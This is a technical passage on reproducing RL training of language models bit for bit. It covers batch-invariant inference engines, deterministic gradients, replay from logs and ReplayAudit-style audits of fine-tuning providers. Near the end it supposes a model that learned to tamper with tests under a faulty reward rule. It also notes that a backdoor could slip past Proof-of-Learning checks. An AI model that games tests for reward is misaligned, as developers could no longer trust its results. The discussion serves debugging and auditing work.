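In some Gemma tests, the deterministic mode was no better than the default. vLLM with FlashAttention 3 matched none of the chunk comparisons and 5 of the 384 prefill comparisons in both modes.

One cause is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby tokens. For these layers, FlashAttention 3 uses the longest sequence in the batch to decide whether to mask more distant tokens, which also affects the tile sizes. A long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one. SGLang's Triton kernels had a different problem. They use different numerical methods for prefill and decode, which also explains the result on Llama.

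These failures don't contradict LMSYS's table, because LMSYS counted distinct outputs from Qwen3-8B, whereas Qin and colleagues compared the logits bit for bit and tested more kinds of variation. They also note that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since a mode designed for batch invariance may not guarantee that prefill and decode agree.

Failures between prefill and decode matter a great deal in RL because a rollout may continue differently after the engine rebuilds its cache, even if the engine passes every batch test.

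### A proof for one engine

Because tests can cover only some of the situations an engine will meet, Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, and formally proved that it satisfies their definition. Vosti chooses its kernels and tile sizes at startup, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them in response to the load. If it has no verified configuration for an operation, it stops with an error instead of trying another kernel.

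The proof has two layers. The engine layer covers scheduling and the cache, and treats each GPU operation as an unknown function that always gives the same result for the same input. Its central rule is that every cached key and value must equal what the model would compute by reading the same text from the beginning with an empty cache. The proof shows that this rule holds when the engine starts and that every step preserves it, including steps that share, delete or recompute parts of the cache. The logits therefore depend only on the request's own text. The verification tool Verus checks this argument.

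To justify the assumption about GPU operations at the kernel level, the researchers wrote a second tool for kernels in the programming language Triton. It compares two calls to the same kernel. For matrix multiplication, one call might process a token alone and the other in a large batch. The tool checks that both calls perform the same operations on that token's numbers, in the same order.

Attention needs an extra step because a long batch may make the kernel loop over masked blocks of text that come after the token. The tool has to show that these extra iterations leave the token's running totals unchanged to the last bit.

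The proof still assumes that the Triton compiler and the GPU carry out the operations as written. It also relies on Qin and colleagues' own translation of the kernels into logic and on the connection between the two layers, which no tool checks. For attention, it assumes that certain inputs are finite numbers, which the engine does not check while running. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, so the tests still matter. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

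Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes on one H200. In a simulated workload of four agents with six turns each, it finished sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes, and it processed prompts more slowly than either engine.

Proving all this took far more work than writing the engine. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and its proof about 65,000, though a computer can check the proof in under a minute.

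### Outside the guarantee

Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can still change with the GPU model or library version, and Vosti's guarantee explicitly excludes changes of hardware and compiler. Zhang and colleagues got one answer per problem on each of the two GPU types they tested, but that does not show that the two types gave the same answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports a method that recovers the exact bits on different NVIDIA GPUs by emulating the original inference in software.

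Some models have no suitable kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models when LMSYS announced it in 2025, and Vosti does not yet support mixture-of-experts models or more than one GPU. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek-V4, a mixture-of-experts model, but a team that trains with 8-bit numbers or an unusual type of attention may have to write its own. Zhang and colleagues leave low-precision formats to future work. No kernel can fix the batch dependence in some mixture-of-experts models, because their routing rule limits how many tokens each expert accepts, and a token may lose its place to tokens from other requests in the batch.

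Even a perfect engine does not guarantee timing. Qin and colleagues' definition requires the same output but sets no deadline for it and does not even require the engine to finish. The four-second delay in the fourth section's example would therefore still put a different question into the first training batch. The trainer also needs to add gradients in a fixed order, which kernels for the forward pass do not ensure.

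## Has a whole reinforcement-learning run been reproduced bit for bit?

Whole runs have been reproduced bit for bit on a small scale. Feng and colleagues' five control runs, which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the Countdown puzzle, matched earlier runs exactly. The developers of two RL libraries also report identical curves from repeated runs. Most of the larger demonstrations instead concern whether the inference engine and the trainer compute the same probabilities.

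### Two kinds of agreement

Even if an inference engine and a trainer give the same tokens the same probabilities under the same weights, two runs with the same seed, code and starting state can end with different weights. Two such runs can also end with the same weights when the engine and trainer give different probabilities.

If the engine and the trainer are both deterministic, the mismatch between them is the same every time, so two runs can still match bit for bit. Even if the two programs agree exactly, the updated weights can differ between runs if the trainer sums its gradients with atomic additions.

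Writers often confuse repeating a training run with making the inference engine and the trainer agree. LMSYS repeated training runs with the RL library slime, but lists true on-policy training, which would require that agreement, as future work. Hatta nevertheless describes the same work as closing the gap between training and inference.

### Deterministic gradients

To repeat a run, the trainer has to compute the same gradients from the same batch every time. Most operations lose little speed when made repeatable. According to *DASH*, training batches are usually large enough to keep a GPU busy with split-K turned off. The main slowdown is in the backward pass of attention, where many cores contribute to the gradient of each query.

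*DASH* ran the same backward pass ten times and measured the largest deviation in any gradient. The deviation was zero with deterministic kernels. With ordinary kernels, it averaged 0.00049 under the causal mask that language models use, which hides later tokens from earlier ones.

In FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, the cores add their contributions in a fixed order. Cores that finish early have to wait, which cuts the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

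*DASH* shortens the wait by changing the order of the work. Suppose each of four cores holds a quarter of the keys and has to contribute to four blocks of queries. If they all begin with block 1, three of them have to wait to add their results. *DASH* starts each core on a different block:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
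| Core 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 |
| Core 3 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
| Core 4 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |

No two cores add to the same block at the same time, and cores 1, 4, 3 and 2 always add to block 1 in that order.

A causal mask makes the work uneven, because every query can attend to the earliest keys but only a few can attend to the latest. *DASH* therefore pairs long tasks with short ones, or processes the query blocks in reverse order. Its idealised model has n cores and m attention heads, and each contribution takes time c to compute and r to add. FlashAttention-3's deterministic schedule takes about

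m × n × (c + r) + (n − 1) × r

and the best schedule takes

m × (n + 1) × (c + r) / 2

which is close to half as long when there are many cores. The measured gain was much smaller, at most 1.28 times the speed of FlashAttention-3's deterministic backward pass. Signals between distant cores take time, and the more complicated schedule can run out of registers, a core's fastest memory. For a whole layer of a language model, training became 2% to 10% faster. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, say that the average gain of about 5% matches their internal experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

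DeepSeek solved the three sources of nondeterminism in DeepSeek-V4's backward pass differently. In sparse attention, each core accumulates gradients in its own buffer, and a later step adds the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, each GPU computes the order of its tokens in advance and writes to a separate buffer on the receiving GPU, so arrival times no longer affect the layout. For the matrix multiplication with only 24 outputs per token, the cores store their partial sums separately and a second kernel adds them. DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal but gives no figure.

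The trainer also has to add gradients across GPUs, because each GPU processes a different part of the batch. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, can choose among several algorithms, and the choice affects the order of the sum. LMSYS fixed that choice, along with several others, for its runs with slime:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention 2 instead of 3 | Deterministic attention gradients |
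| Megatron's deterministic mode | Deterministic operations in the trainer |
| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | The same communication pattern every time |
| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | No nondeterministic algorithms in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | A fixed amount of working memory for cuBLAS |
| PyTorch's deterministic algorithms, in strict mode | An error if an operation has no deterministic version |

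Similar settings have been used on a much larger model. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes RL on a 285-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V4, using 32 GB300 GPUs. The engineers fixed most of the same library settings to avoid random spikes in the KL loss, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%. The engine generated rollouts in 8-bit precision while the trainer used BF16, and their log-probabilities differed by about 0.023 at the first step. The post doesn't report a repeat of the run, so it is evidence that deterministic settings are practical at this size, but not that they are enough to reproduce a run bit for bit.

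### Repeating a run

Before the engineers made slime's trainer fully deterministic, repeated runs gave the same responses and losses for the first iterations. With the settings in the table, the two Qwen3-8B runs had identical curves, but LMSYS does not report how long the runs were or what hardware they used.

Identical curves over a thousand steps are much stronger evidence that the weights match than identical curves over ten. Any difference in the weights should be amplified until the curves diverge, but this may take more steps than a short run has. In Chang and colleagues' repeated pretraining runs, the differences in the weights did not show in the logged loss until at least step 7.

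Rewards can hide differences for even longer, because they depend on the text and change only if a token changes. *ScaleRLT* (2026), on RL for models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly, compared rollouts from two sets of kernels. The tokens matched in every pair, but the log-probabilities were never bitwise identical. The trainer could reproduce a rollout's log-probabilities exactly only by using the same kernel, batches and sequence of steps. When it did, they matched in all 167 main test cases.

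The RL library verl has a feature similar to slime's. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that the feature gives two runs bitwise identical reward curves. verl supports it with the vLLM engine, but not with SGLang or TensorRT-LLM.

Besides using deterministic operations, verl has to control which copy of the engine receives each request. It derives the random seed from the copy's number, so the same question sent to a different copy would get different random numbers. verl therefore assigns requests by a fixed rule and gives each one its own priority rather than relying on arrival order. If a reward model scores the responses, it must process them one at a time because its interface does not support batch invariance. Hu and colleagues estimate that the feature reduces throughput by 10% to 30% without a reward model, and possibly by much more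 with one. They recommend it for debugging and research but not for production.

The end-to-end test in verl trains Qwen2.5-0.5B with PPO twice, for five steps each time, on two GPUs. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the loss curves still agreed after five steps, so a test this short could miss a small difference in the gradients. If PyTorch has no deterministic version of an operation, verl also continues with a warning, whereas slime's strict setting stops the run. A verl user should therefore check the warnings and compare the final weights as well as the curves.

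The feature does not cover rollouts in which the model uses tools over several turns. Hu and colleagues call this limitation inherent, because tools take varying amounts of time, which changes the order in which the engine receives requests. That seems too strong for synchronous training. A late request would still produce the same tokens if the engine were fully batch-invariant and seeds were attached to each request rather than to a copy of the engine. The tools would also have to return the same results, and the trainer would have to wait for the late rollout.

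### Making engine and trainer agree

In November 2025, engineers from vLLM and TorchTitan, a trainer built on PyTorch, trained Qwen3-1.7B on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They checked every kernel in the forward pass and made TorchTitan use the same kernels as vLLM. The KL divergence between the two programs was exactly zero throughout the 100 steps, and the reward rose faster and higher than with ordinary kernels.

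The run was 2.4 times slower than the ordinary version and synchronous, with the engine and the trainer alternating on a single machine, which the engineers say is not very common at large scale. They wrote new backward passes for the imported kernels but do not report a second run with the same seed, so the experiment does not show that the gradients repeat.

The engineers had to keep two copies of the model's code, one in each program, and any small change to either could break the agreement. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a later version in which both programs share one definition of the model, which also lets them share compiled code. With this and other improvements, ten training steps of Qwen3-0.6B on eight H100 GPUs took 70 seconds instead of 446. But PyTorch still lists selective optimisation that preserves exact agreement as future work, so the two programs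 may not agree exactly in the fastest configuration.

*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) extends the approach to mixture-of-experts models in the RL library SkyRL. The engine and the trainer load a shared specification that lists the kernel and numerical settings for each operation, including how to split every sum. The software compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the specification each one loaded to confirm that they match. It starts only with GPU counts for which the developers have shown that the results stay the same.

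Jiang tested this on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Some of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of attention that keeps a running state instead of a cache of keys and values. An engine normally updates that state one token at a time, while a trainer processes the tokens in chunks. The two methods round differently, which adds another source of mismatch. If the trainer also works token by token, a training pass through the layer takes 4.4 times as long.

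Jiang's solution first computes the state at the start of every chunk, then processes the chunks in parallel, one token at a time within each. During generation, the engine corrects its state at regular intervals to match the chunk calculation. A training pass through the layer then takes only 43% longer than normal.

Jiang claims zero mismatch only for the operations that the specification covers. In 50 steps of synchronous training on eight H100 GPUs, the average step took 1,534 seconds, 25% longer than the 1,225 seconds in the ordinary run, and the reward was not meaningfully higher. The lack of improvement over 50 steps is consistent with the evidence that a mismatch can make training collapse, because some of the failures in the VeXact experiments began only after several hundred steps.

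Agreement may matter sooner for other models. Jiang cites a run in which the company Fireworks trained GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A second run with exact agreement clipped no tokens and remained stable.

The slowdown is also shrinking. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because engines choose among them according to the batch. When they fixed the few values that influence this choice, seeded rollouts from models as large as Llama-3.1-70B repeated bit for bit in different batches, and a trainer using the same kernels matched every log-probability. Rollout time per token rose by only 3%. Reproducing a whole run would also require deterministic gradients.

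### Open-1B, a pretraining run built for checking

Bit-for-bit reproduction has advanced further in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders can repeat any step and check every bit of the result, even on different hardware. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs.

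Deterministic library settings normally promise the same result only on the same type of hardware. Gensyn's own library, RepOps, removes several further differences between NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors:

- It adds the numbers in every sum in the same order on all hardware.
- It always rounds twice when calculating a × b + c, because some hardware rounds after each operation and some only at the end.
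- It replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero, as Apple GPUs do.
- It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how the hardware divides the work.

The data order depends only on the seed and the dataset. The software arranges all the text in one sequence of numbered windows. With 48 GPUs, GPU 0 takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. A single GPU that repeats the step processes the same windows one after another.

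The GPUs also combine their gradients in a fixed order. Within a machine, each GPU collects the contributions to its share of the gradient and adds them in numerical order. Between machines, the GPUs combine these sums in a fixed tree, as in Zhang and colleagues' kernels. One device can imitate this by computing all 48 contributions in turn and adding them in the same pattern.

After every step, the software hashes each GPU's data, weights, gradients and optimizer state. A change in a single bit gives a different hash. Training stopped and restarted from checkpoints several times, repeating some steps each time, and the engineers compared the new hashes with the old ones to confirm that those steps had been repeated exactly. The matching hashes are direct evidence of exact repetition in a real run on several machines, although only for the repeated steps.

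The price was high. Donaghy and colleagues measured these speeds on six machines with eight GPUs each:

| Version | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, BF16 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, BF16 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit integers | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit integers, with hashes at every step | 169,400 |

The reported slowdown of about five times is for 8-bit arithmetic without hashes, compared with ordinary BF16. With hashes, as in the actual run, training was 6.7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch. If both versions use BF16, the reproducible one is 8.8 times slower.

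Partly because of this, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it averages 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo. The 8-bit arithmetic also raised the final loss by about 0.2 compared with ordinary BF16 training on the same data.

At the speed measured on one machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each check a few steps. This works because the data for every step are known in advance. Someone with the state at the start of step 50,000 can check that step without repeating the 49,999 before it.

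Because the policy generates the data in RL, checking step 50,000 from the seed would also require regenerating its rollouts with the exact weights that produced them. Those rollouts vary in length, so the batches in the inference engine keep changing, whereas every Open-1B GPU always processed four sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time. The order in which GPUs finish also doesn't affect a pretraining run, as long as they wait for one another. An RL developer who adopted Open-1B's methods would have to extend them to the inference engine and to a much less regular workload.

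### The distance to a large asynchronous run

Prime Intellect trains GLM-5 with RL on software engineering tasks, using 28 H200 machines, sequences of up to 131,000 tokens, and 256 rollouts per batch. The demonstrations of exact agreement are smaller than this run or test only part of a run.

| Source | Model | Length | Hardware | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, slime | Qwen3-8B | Not given | Not given | Curves of two runs |
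| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 steps | 2 GPUs | Reward curves of two runs |
| vLLM | Qwen3-1.7B | 100 steps | 1 machine | Engine and trainer |
| Jiang | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50 steps | 8 GPUs | Engine and trainer, for specified operations |
| Xin and colleagues | Up to Llama-3.1-70B | Rollouts only | Several GPUs | Repeated rollouts, and engine and trainer |

Most of the parts needed to reproduce a large synchronous run bit for bit exist separately. DeepSeek has deterministic gradients for mixture-of-experts models, Jiang's kernels give the same results when the model is divided differently among GPUs, and Open-1B adds gradients across machines in a fixed order. Hatta calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, which seems fair for synchronous training on fixed hardware. Someone still has to combine these parts and accept a slower run.

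According to Jiang, the TorchTitan team has since worked on exact agreement between engine and trainer in asynchronous RL. That agreement would give the trainer the right probability for every token, but a short delay could still change which rollouts the trainer receives, so the run might not repeat. Neither LMSYS nor Hu and colleagues claim to have reproduced an asynchronous run.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers who tested their own software. Feng and colleagues' control runs are an exception, because they were studying honesty and used exact repetition only to check their experiment. Outsiders can try some of the other tests, because verl includes its test script, vLLM published instructions for its run, and Jiang released the code for *IsoExec*.

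Open-1B gives outsiders the most material for checking a run, with the full dataset, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software for repeating a step and comparing its hashes. But they must rely on RepOps, the developer's proprietary arithmetic library, and would have to repeat all 80,957 steps to confirm the whole run.

RL developers could publish similar hashes for each batch of rollouts and for the weights after each update. Someone who repeated the run and got different results could then use the first mismatched hash to find the step where the runs diverged and whether the rollouts or the update had changed, which identical curves cannot show.

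## Can a run be replayed from records rather than from its seed?

Replaying from records avoids most of the obstacles to repeating a run from its seed. The original run can use an ordinary inference engine, asynchronous workers and live tools, as long as the software logs everything the trainer receives. To replay the run, an engineer feeds the log to the trainer in the original order. The engine and the tools don't run again, so their timing and rounding can't affect the replay.

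Xia and colleagues describe each training step as a function:

state after step i = T(state after step i − 1, batch i)

If the trainer's computation is deterministic, the same starting state and batches give the same weights after every step. The trainer therefore has to use deterministic kernels in both the original run and the replay, because they can't be added to the original run after it has finished. No developer appears to have published a bit-for-bit replay of a large RL run from its log, but tests on other kinds of training suggest that it is feasible.

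Programmers already debug ordinary software this way, and some have extended the method to agents. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that records every response from a model or a tool and supplies those responses during a replay. Nakajima stresses that only replaying an existing log is deterministic, and running the agent again can still give a different result.

### What the log has to contain

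| Record | Source of variation it removes |
|---|---|
| Token IDs of prompts, responses and tool results | Random draws, batch-dependent arithmetic in the engine, changing tool output |
| Log-probability of each token when the engine drew it | Disagreement between engine and trainer |
| Policy version of each token | Uncertainty about which weights wrote which part of a rollout |
| Rewards, and which tokens count in the loss | Flaky tests, timeouts, inconsistent graders |
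| Rollouts in each batch, their order and their division into micro-batches | Timing, and the order of sums in the trainer |
| Experts chosen for each token | Different expert choices in engine and trainer |
| Complete checkpoints at intervals | Missing optimizer, scheduler or random-number state when a replay starts mid-run |

The log must store token IDs because a chat transcript is not an exact record of what the model generated. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, points out that converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. For example, a model might generate "replay" as "re" followed by "play", and the software might later encode it as a single token. The trainer would then compute the probability of a token the model never generated. The template that formats a conversation can also change earlier messages, and the software around an agent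 can leave out internal content.

Occamy's developers therefore send every model call through a proxy, which records the exact tokens that enter and leave the model. When a tool returns a result, the software converts only the new text into tokens and keeps the existing ones. If the software shortens a long conversation, the proxy stores the prompt before and after the change, along with the origin of any summary. An episode whose prompt changes for no recorded reason stays available for audit, but the trainer does not use it.

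A replay doesn't always need every item in the table. If the log records which rollouts entered each batch, the trainer doesn't have to repeat the staleness filter that selected them, so it may not need the policy versions. An investigator would use those to find out which weights generated a passage. The trainer needs the expert records only if the original run used routing replay. Without routing replay, the trainer selected its own experts, and a deterministic trainer will select the same ones again.

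### How much space the records take

To estimate the size of the records, suppose each step uses 512 rollouts of 8,000 tokens, or about 4.1 million tokens. Storing each token's ID in four bytes, its log-probability in four and its policy version in two takes 10 bytes per token, or 41 MB per step. If the model has 61 mixture-of-experts layers and uses 8 experts in each, recording which experts each token used, at two bytes per expert, takes another 976 bytes per token, or about 4 GB per step.

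The table below uses the 840 GB checkpoint size given in the first section for a 70-billion-parameter model. A model with 61 mixture-of-experts layers could well be larger.

| Record | Average per step | Run of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs, log-probabilities and policy versions | 41 MB | 41 GB |
| Expert choices | 4 GB | 4 TB |
| Complete checkpoint every 50 steps | 17 GB | 17 TB |

One checkpoint takes as much space as the token records of about 20,000 steps, so a developer has little reason to delete them. Records take more space when agents have very long histories. DeepSeek designed its RL software for sequences of up to a million tokens. If all 512 rollouts in a step were that long, the step would need about 5 GB for the token records and 500 GB for the expert choices.

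DeepSeek already separates the small description of each rollout from its large per-token data. Its software can load the descriptions for a whole batch, shuffle the rollouts and plan their layout before it loads any per-token data. DeepSeek did this to save memory, but it would also suit an archive, because an engineer could look up which rollouts a batch contained without reading gigabytes of data.

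Saving fewer checkpoints takes less space but makes replays longer. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, an engineer who wants to examine step 1,037 restores step 1,000 and replays 37 steps. The replay uses the recorded rollouts instead of generating them again, so if generation took 80% of the original time, those 37 steps take about as long as 7 original ones.

The original run also has to use deterministic training, which is slower. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues measured steps that took 13% longer with sequences of 512 tokens and 50% longer with 2,048. Almost all of the slowdown came from the deterministic kernels, since hashing and saving the records added less than 1%. RL sequences are often much longer than 2,048 tokens, but training is only part of an RL step. If training makes up 20% of a step and takes 50% longer, the whole step takes 10% longer.

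### Why the trainer has to match exactly

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, found that a replay with tiny rounding differences can do much worse than a fresh run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with MaxRL, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and saved every batch. They then restarted from the same base model and trained it on the saved batches in order, with the same rewards and settings. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first, then fell nearly to zero by step 100.

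In live training, the rollouts come from the current policy, so an answer that has become unlikely rarely appears again. A replay lacks this feedback because its rollouts are fixed. Suppose the original model gave a certain wrong answer 20% of the time, but the replayed model has drifted and gives it only 5% of the time. The answer still makes up 20% of the recorded batch, so the trainer keeps lowering its probability as though the replayed model gave it that often.

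Sheng, Gu and colleagues express this with KL divergences. Let π be the original policy at some step, π̂ the replayed policy, and π⁺ the original policy restricted to right answers. For a given question, the trainer on average moves the weights in the direction that increases

−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂)

The first term pulls the replayed policy towards the correct answers in the log. The second comes from subtracting the average reward when computing the advantages, and it pushes the replayed policy away from the original one. This second term has no effect while the two policies are identical, but it can increase any difference that appears between them.

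Correcting for the difference with truncated importance sampling helped the replay follow the original run until about step 600, but the replay then fell sharply and only partly recovered. The experiments do not show which numerical differences started the drift, but the theory implies that a replay with deterministic updates would not have drifted.

The same researchers also recovered the scores by training the base model to imitate every recorded response, right or wrong, with one update per batch and no rewards. Imitation pulls the model back towards the policy that generated the batch, so it corrects drift instead of amplifying it. Over 1,000 steps, the average gap from the original scores was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

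The order of the batches mattered a great deal. With the order reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model imitated older and older policies.

This is a form of statistical reproduction, and the comparison covers only benchmark scores. It would not help an engineer investigate a loss spike, because it does not repeat any of the original updates.

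Developers have reason to be careful about who receives a log, because giving an auditor the rollouts may also give away much of what the RL run achieved. When the base model was trained repeatedly to imitate only the last of the 1,000 batches, it came within one percentage point of the original's final score on each of three benchmarks. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned about as much from the log as from new samples of the finished model, as measured by two mathematics tests.

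### Tools, tests and graders

The trainer can replay a run without any working tools or websites, because the log contains what the model saw and the reward it earned. The environment must be repeatable when the model has to act again, either to regenerate a rollout or to try a different action.

| Source of variation | Needed to replay the trainer | Needed for the model to act again |
|---|---|---|
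| Tool output | The tokens the model received | The same files, processes and software versions |
| Timeouts | The resulting error message or reward | A limit that does not depend on the server's load |
| Flaky tests | The reward | Tests that always give the same result |
| Live websites | The page as the model saw it | A saved copy of every page the model might open |
| Model-based graders | The score | The same grader, with repeatable output |

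In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a coding agent by sending it back to an earlier point in a task to try another action, which requires repeatable environments. They first removed tasks with unreliable tests. They ran each task's known correct solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if the results were the same each time.

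This removed 6.8% of the tasks from the SWE-Gym collection and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, leaving 3,472. Most of the unreliable SWE-Gym tasks depended on the order in which Python goes through a set, on randomised hashes, or on the time zone.

Three runs cannot catch every flaky test. If a task's tests fail at random 10% of the time, the chance of three identical results is

0.9³ + 0.1³ ≈ 73%

so the filter would usually keep it. The filter also checks only the correct solution, and an agent's own code might behave unpredictably in ways that the correct solution does not.

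Installing software also introduces variation because packages change over time. Li, Wang and colleagues redirected installations to a private copy of the package index in which every version stays fixed. For the few tasks whose tests contact websites, they recorded the requests and responses while running the correct solution. During training, the software returns the recorded response if a request has the same method, address and content as a recorded one. Otherwise, it reports an error, and the researchers exclude the task.

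Some variation remained, for example in the order in which the file system lists files. A separate measurement suggests how much coding agents' results can vary without training. When the researchers evaluated an untrained agent three times with greedy decoding, its score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which includes variation from both the inference engine and the sandboxes.

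Recorded traffic works best when the agent makes the same requests again. A web agent that clicks a different link needs a page that nobody saved, and the live site may have changed since the original run. Graders on a hosted service have a similar problem, because the provider may have replaced the model. Nakajima's software stores each response under a hash of the complete request, so even a small change to the grader's prompt leads to a new call. Its strict mode compares the replay with the log event by event and stops at the first difference, so an engineer can see where the replay departs from the recorded run.

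### Auditing a provider's records

ReplayAudit, the system that Xia and colleagues built, uses records to check a company that fine-tunes a model for a client. A dishonest provider might skip updates to save money, change the learning rate or invent its logs. The audit works as follows:

1. For every step, the provider hashes a record of the data, the loss, the size of the weight change and the training state. It also saves a complete checkpoint every few steps.
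2. After the last step, the provider seals the records, so that any later edit would change the hashes.
3. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to check, which keeps the provider from preparing for them.
4. For each of these steps, the auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the training and compares every bit.

Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they planted a false loss, a false weight change and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. It then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported a weight change of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit ended there, before it reached the skipped update. Targeted checks caught both the skipped update and the false loss.

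In further tests, the replay reproduced all 2,100 steps bit for bit (900 each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 for Qwen2.5-14B). The auditor needs the same type of GPU and software as the provider.

Checking a few random steps can easily miss a few bad ones. If 5 of 200 steps are false and the auditor draws 10, the chance of drawing at least one false step is

1 − (195/200) × (194/199) × … × (186/191) ≈ 23%

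With a checkpoint every five steps, the replays also cover many steps that the auditor did not draw. This raised the chance of covering a false step to 55% in one test case.

To improve the odds of picking a false step, ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes are. It takes about 80% of the sample from the top 15%, or every step in that group if the sample is large enough, and draws the rest at random from all the steps not yet chosen. Xia and colleagues calculated how many steps an auditor must draw for a 90% chance of picking a false one, then timed audits of that size on an honest run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

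| Deviations in 100 steps | Steps to draw at random | Steps to draw with ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Ranking made the audit slower for skipped updates because none of them were in the top 15%. The auditor would use 15 of the 46 draws on that group without finding one, and would need the other 31 to find a skipped update among the remaining 85 steps. The savings are also somewhat artificial because Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes knowing how many deviations they had planted and how many the ranking had caught, which a real auditor would not know.

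ReplayAudit builds on older methods such as Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. Proof-of-Learning also saves intermediate states and replays selected intervals, starting with the largest updates. It accepts a replay that is numerically close to the record. Xia and colleagues cite a 2023 critique in which Fang and colleagues warned that this tolerance lets a dishonest provider build up small, unnoticed changes to the model. Donaghy and colleagues say that Proof-of-Learning gives only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor, because a few data points may be enough to insert one.

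Verde, which Arun and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. It relies on refereed delegation, in which several providers do the same work and a referee recomputes the disputed part if their results differ.

Xia and colleagues tested ReplayAudit only on supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, so its success does not yet show that RL audits would work. LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. The checkpoints are therefore small, and even the 14-billion-parameter run needed only 64 GiB of GPU memory. Large RL runs may update every weight of a much bigger model across many machines. Replaying them would require deterministic communication between machines, which Open-1B's developers built for pretraining.

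RL also gives the provider a new way to cheat. It could generate 100 responses to each question, log only the 16 it prefers and follow the agreed procedure from then on. Each logged token would have a plausible probability, and every update would replay correctly. An auditor could detect the selection by regenerating a few groups of responses with the recorded weights, but only if the engine is batch-invariant and the provider committed to its random seeds in advance.

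### Changing a reward after the fact

With records, an engineer can find out which rollouts most affected an update by having the trainer recompute the gradient of each one. The engineer can also change a recorded reward and replay the update, which would give the resulting weights to the last bit. In the first section's example, one more right answer changed the advantages of all 16 responses.

That answer is exact for only one update. The new weights would have generated different rollouts at the next step, but the log contains only rollouts from the old weights. If the engineer continues with the recorded rollouts, the replayed policy learns from another policy's data, as it did in the replays that collapsed.

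Even a stable replay would not show what the model would have learned under a different reward rule. Suppose the original model learned to tamper with tests because a faulty rule rewarded tampering, and an engineer corrects the rule in the log. Under the corrected rule, the model might have stopped tampering after 50 steps and spent the rest of the run on honest solutions. The log has no rollouts of that kind because it contains hundreds of steps of increasingly skilful tampering instead.

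To find out what would probably have happened, the engineer has to train again from a checkpoint:

1. Restore the complete state from just before the suspected cause.
2. Continue training several times with the original rule, using new rollouts and different seeds.
3. Do the same with the corrected rule.
4. Compare how often the behaviour appears.

Suppose the model tampers in 8 of 10 continuations with the original rule and 2 of 10 with the corrected one. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 49% to 94% and 6% to 51%. The rule probably matters, but the intervals overlap slightly, so ten continuations of each kind can reliably detect only large effects. Twenty continuations of 500 steps also require 10,000 steps in total, ten times as many as a 1,000-step run, and each step includes the slow generation that a replay avoids.

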